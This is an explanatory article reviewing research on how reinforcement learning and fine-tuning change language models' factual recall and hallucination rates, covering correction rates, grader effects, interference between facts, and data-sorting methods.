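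Results on the test questions also suggest that training mostly made the model more likely to give right answers it could already produce. On Natural Questions, the trained models corrected about 52% of errors where the right answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of 128 samples before training, but only 6–13% where it had never appeared. One or two attempts after training were about as likely to include a right answer as 16 to 32 attempts before it. With 256 attempts, the trained model's advantage nearly disappeared. If training had added many new facts, that advantage should have remained clear.

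It is less clear how practice on one question improves recall on another. Learning to name Oasis doesn't teach a model who wrote a particular novel, so training must also change something more general about how the model chooses an answer. *Beyond Reasoning* doesn't identify that change.

### Better recall or better guessing?

A model could also score higher by guessing better. It might learn, for example, that the United States is a good guess for a film's country of origin.

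The correction rates are the best evidence against this. Suppose a model gives equal probability to ten candidate answers and has stored nothing that favours any of them. The correct one would make up about a tenth of its samples, and training would move it to the top about a tenth of the time. In fact, training moved correct answers with that share of samples to the top about half the time. Learning which answers are common could improve a model's guesses, but probably not by that much. Training on one question set also improved accuracy on the others, except SimpleQA. That improvement is harder to explain if the model only learned guesses suited to one set.

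Some of the gain seems to come from wording, though. To check the judge, the researchers had people mark 100 answers from before training and 100 from after. The judge accepted 45 of the first group and 59 of the second, a gain of 14. People accepted 56 and 64, a gain of 8. They also accepted 11 of the 55 pre-training answers that the judge had marked wrong. So some of the errors that training appeared to correct may have been correct answers in wording the judge rejected. The samples are too small to show how much of the gain this explains.

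Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, found almost no improvement in recall on new questions. They also trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, but gave half a point for "I don't know". When they prevented the trained models from declining to answer, those trained with knowledgeable graders were within half a percentage point of their original accuracy. A grader's knowledge corrected only about one in a hundred answers to new questions. However, the form of the answers did carry over to new questions. After training with one grader, Llama answered Natural Questions in full sentences, and a third of its previously wrong answers became correct.

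The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Yue and Vance's training may have been too light to improve recall. They used 750 training questions in each run, a small adapter and a much stronger penalty for departing from the original model. Still, the contrast shows that rewarding right answers doesn't automatically make stored facts easier to reach.

### Does the reward encourage invention?

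*Beyond Reasoning* reports accuracy but not how often the models declined to answer. Its reward gives no credit for "I don't know", which creates the same incentive to guess as ordinary accuracy scores.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this incentive on Llama 2 7B. The model gained 2 points for a right answer and lost 3 for a wrong one. With the same 3-point penalty for declining, it guessed more often as questions became less familiar, but with no penalty for declining, it declined more often instead. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that standard reinforcement learning could cut refusals on unanswerable maths problems by more than 80%. Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable largely restored the refusals.

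A right-or-wrong reward can reduce the total number of false answers, as it did for Llama in Gao and colleagues' experiment, even though the trained model never declined to answer. The reward therefore helps with corrupted recall but does not stop the model from inventing answers when it has stored no relevant facts.

Letting the model reason before it answers creates another problem, because training then rewards the whole response, including any false statements in the reasoning. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, extracted false statements from reasoning that had led to right answers. After training rewarded those responses, six models became 4.83 percentage points more likely on average to choose the false statements in multiple-choice tests. For false statements from questions outside the training set, the rise was only 0.17 points.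 The effect was nearly the same whether or not the model had retracted the statement later in its reasoning. It was strongest on the hardest questions, where the rare successful response gets the largest advantage. Short direct answers avoid most of this risk because they contain little besides the answer.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

Ordinary fine-tuning can make a model practise answers it never learned. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested what this does to Google's PaLM 2 in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They sorted template questions into categories by how often the model answered correctly under ten prompts, each with four solved examples. For each prompt, they collected one greedy answer and 16 sampled ones, or 170 answers per question. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets of examples from each category.

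| Training examples | Test accuracy at best point | Test accuracy after 50 passes | Accuracy on highly known facts after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known (greedy answer always right) | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known (greedy answer sometimes right) | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known (only sampled answers ever right) | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown (never right) | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

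The test facts were not in the training data, so the last column shows damage to facts that the model could previously recall easily. Most of this damage came late in training. The model learned unknown examples much more slowly than known ones, and it had learned few of the unknown ones when it performed best. Stopping training at that point avoided most of the damage.

In mixed training sets, a simple equation fitted test accuracy well:

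accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, each as a share of the training set. In a set that is half known and half unknown, learning all the known examples adds about 3.7 points, and then learning all the unknown ones subtracts about 4.2. The actual fall from the peak in such a set was also 4.2 points, from 43.0% to 38.8%.

Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learns a habit of giving answers it has no basis for. Experiments by Kang and colleagues support this for questions a model can't answer. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions in which the correct option for unfamiliar questions was always B or C. The model then tended to choose B or C on new unfamiliar questions. But a habit of guessing doesn't explain as well why a model would fail on facts it used to recall every time.

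### Are the old facts lost or only harder to reach?

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* that new facts interfere with old ones. They taught Qwen2.5 1.5B which country each made-up place was in. Some places had realistic names such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. Learning a million facts about places with realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, whereas learning a million about places with codes lowered it by at most 4.

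Their explanation treats each name's hidden state as a key to its answer. To a first approximation, learning a new fact changes an old one by

change = learning rate × effect on the answer × overlap between the two keys

Bergadena's key overlaps with Milan's, so teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer about Milan towards Greece. A random code's key overlaps much less with Milan's. A guessing habit could also explain the result, because a habit learned from codes might not carry over to names. But the hidden states of real places changed about twice as much when the model learned realistic names as when it learned codes, which favours interference.

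Interference could erase a fact or only block access to it. In *MoRFI*, Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026) fine-tuned three models on seven mixtures of known and unknown facts, ranging from all known to all unknown. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that rose or fell steadily as the share of unknown facts increased. They then steered these features one at a time in the models trained for 50 passes on unknown facts alone.

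| | Trained on unknown facts | Same model with the best feature steered | Trained on known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.1% | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 15.7% | 21.9% | 31.9% |

Steering a single feature narrowed the gap by 21–39%. Depending on the feature, the model trained on known facts also correctly answered 72–87% of the questions that steering fixed. Dimakopoulos and colleagues conclude that the models still stored some facts they could no longer access, which would make those errors corrupted recall.

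But many of the recovered answers were countries or capitals, and two of the most effective features in Llama respond to places. Steering might make the model more inclined to name a likely country. The other model may have guessed some of the same answers, so the overlap doesn't rule this out. Steering also pushed the features well past their levels in the model trained on known facts. The researchers don't claim to have found the mechanism of forgetting.

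### The same example can help or harm

These experiments suggest that a fine-tuning example can help a model use what it knows if it already knows the fact, but the same example can damage recall of other facts if the model has to learn it from scratch. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) reports a similar result for longer answers, with models hallucinating least after training on claims that they internally represented as true.

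The rule shouldn't simply divide facts into stored and missing, however. PaLM 2 sometimes produced the weakly known facts, so a test that requires only one right answer would count them as stored, yet prolonged training on them did harm. In *Beyond Reasoning*, facts that were even harder to produce made the best training examples. This is probably because reinforcement learning rewards an answer only after the model has produced it, while fine-tuning trains the model on the answer whether or not the model can produce it. When a fact is missing, all the attempts usually fail and the question has little effect. A lucky guess can still earn a reward, but Yue and Vance found that models memorised wrongly rewarded answers for the particular question and hardly carried them over to new ones.

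### What sorting would take

Sorting a fine-tuning set requires testing the model on every fact in it. Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million answers to label their data. At the same rate, a million examples would take 170 million answers. With the 20 attempts per question that Kaplan and colleagues used, they would take 20 million. Longer texts would first have to be split into separate facts, each with its own test question. The labels apply only to the model tested, and they can go out of date during training.

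Yue and Vance tried a method that needs no reference answers. Before training, they sampled 32 answers from the model to each of 750 questions. If at least 20 agreed, training rewarded that answer, and otherwise it rewarded only "I don't know". On average, this worked about as well as training with an answer key, but it did worse where the model was often consistently wrong. Reinforcement learning can also reuse the attempts it already generates, as *CalibraRL* (2026) does for models that look up information.

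Developers might be able to avoid sorting. Kaplan and colleagues used *self-distillation*, which penalizes a model when its predictions move away from those of an earlier copy. This cut the loss of old facts from about 15 points to 2, while the model learned nearly as many new ones. Training only the attention layers also protected old facts, but the model learned almost no new ones. Both methods also reduced forgetting on 15,000 ordinary instruction examples.

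The harm from mislabelling depends on the direction of the mistake. If 10% of a fine-tuning set consists of unknown facts mislabelled as known, and the model learns them all, the fitted equation for PaLM 2 predicts accuracy about 1.6 points lower than with known facts in their place. Early stopping would avoid much of that loss.

Labelling stored facts as missing can do more concentrated damage if the model then learns to decline questions about them. Yue and Vance changed the grader's verdict on 12 correct answers about the capitals of former states, out of 750 training questions. Llama declined 5% of the new questions about such capitals that it could previously answer when the grader accepted all 12 answers, and 90% when the grader rejected them all. Its overall refusal rate stayed between 6% and 8%, so a developer would have to check refusals by type of question to notice the loss.
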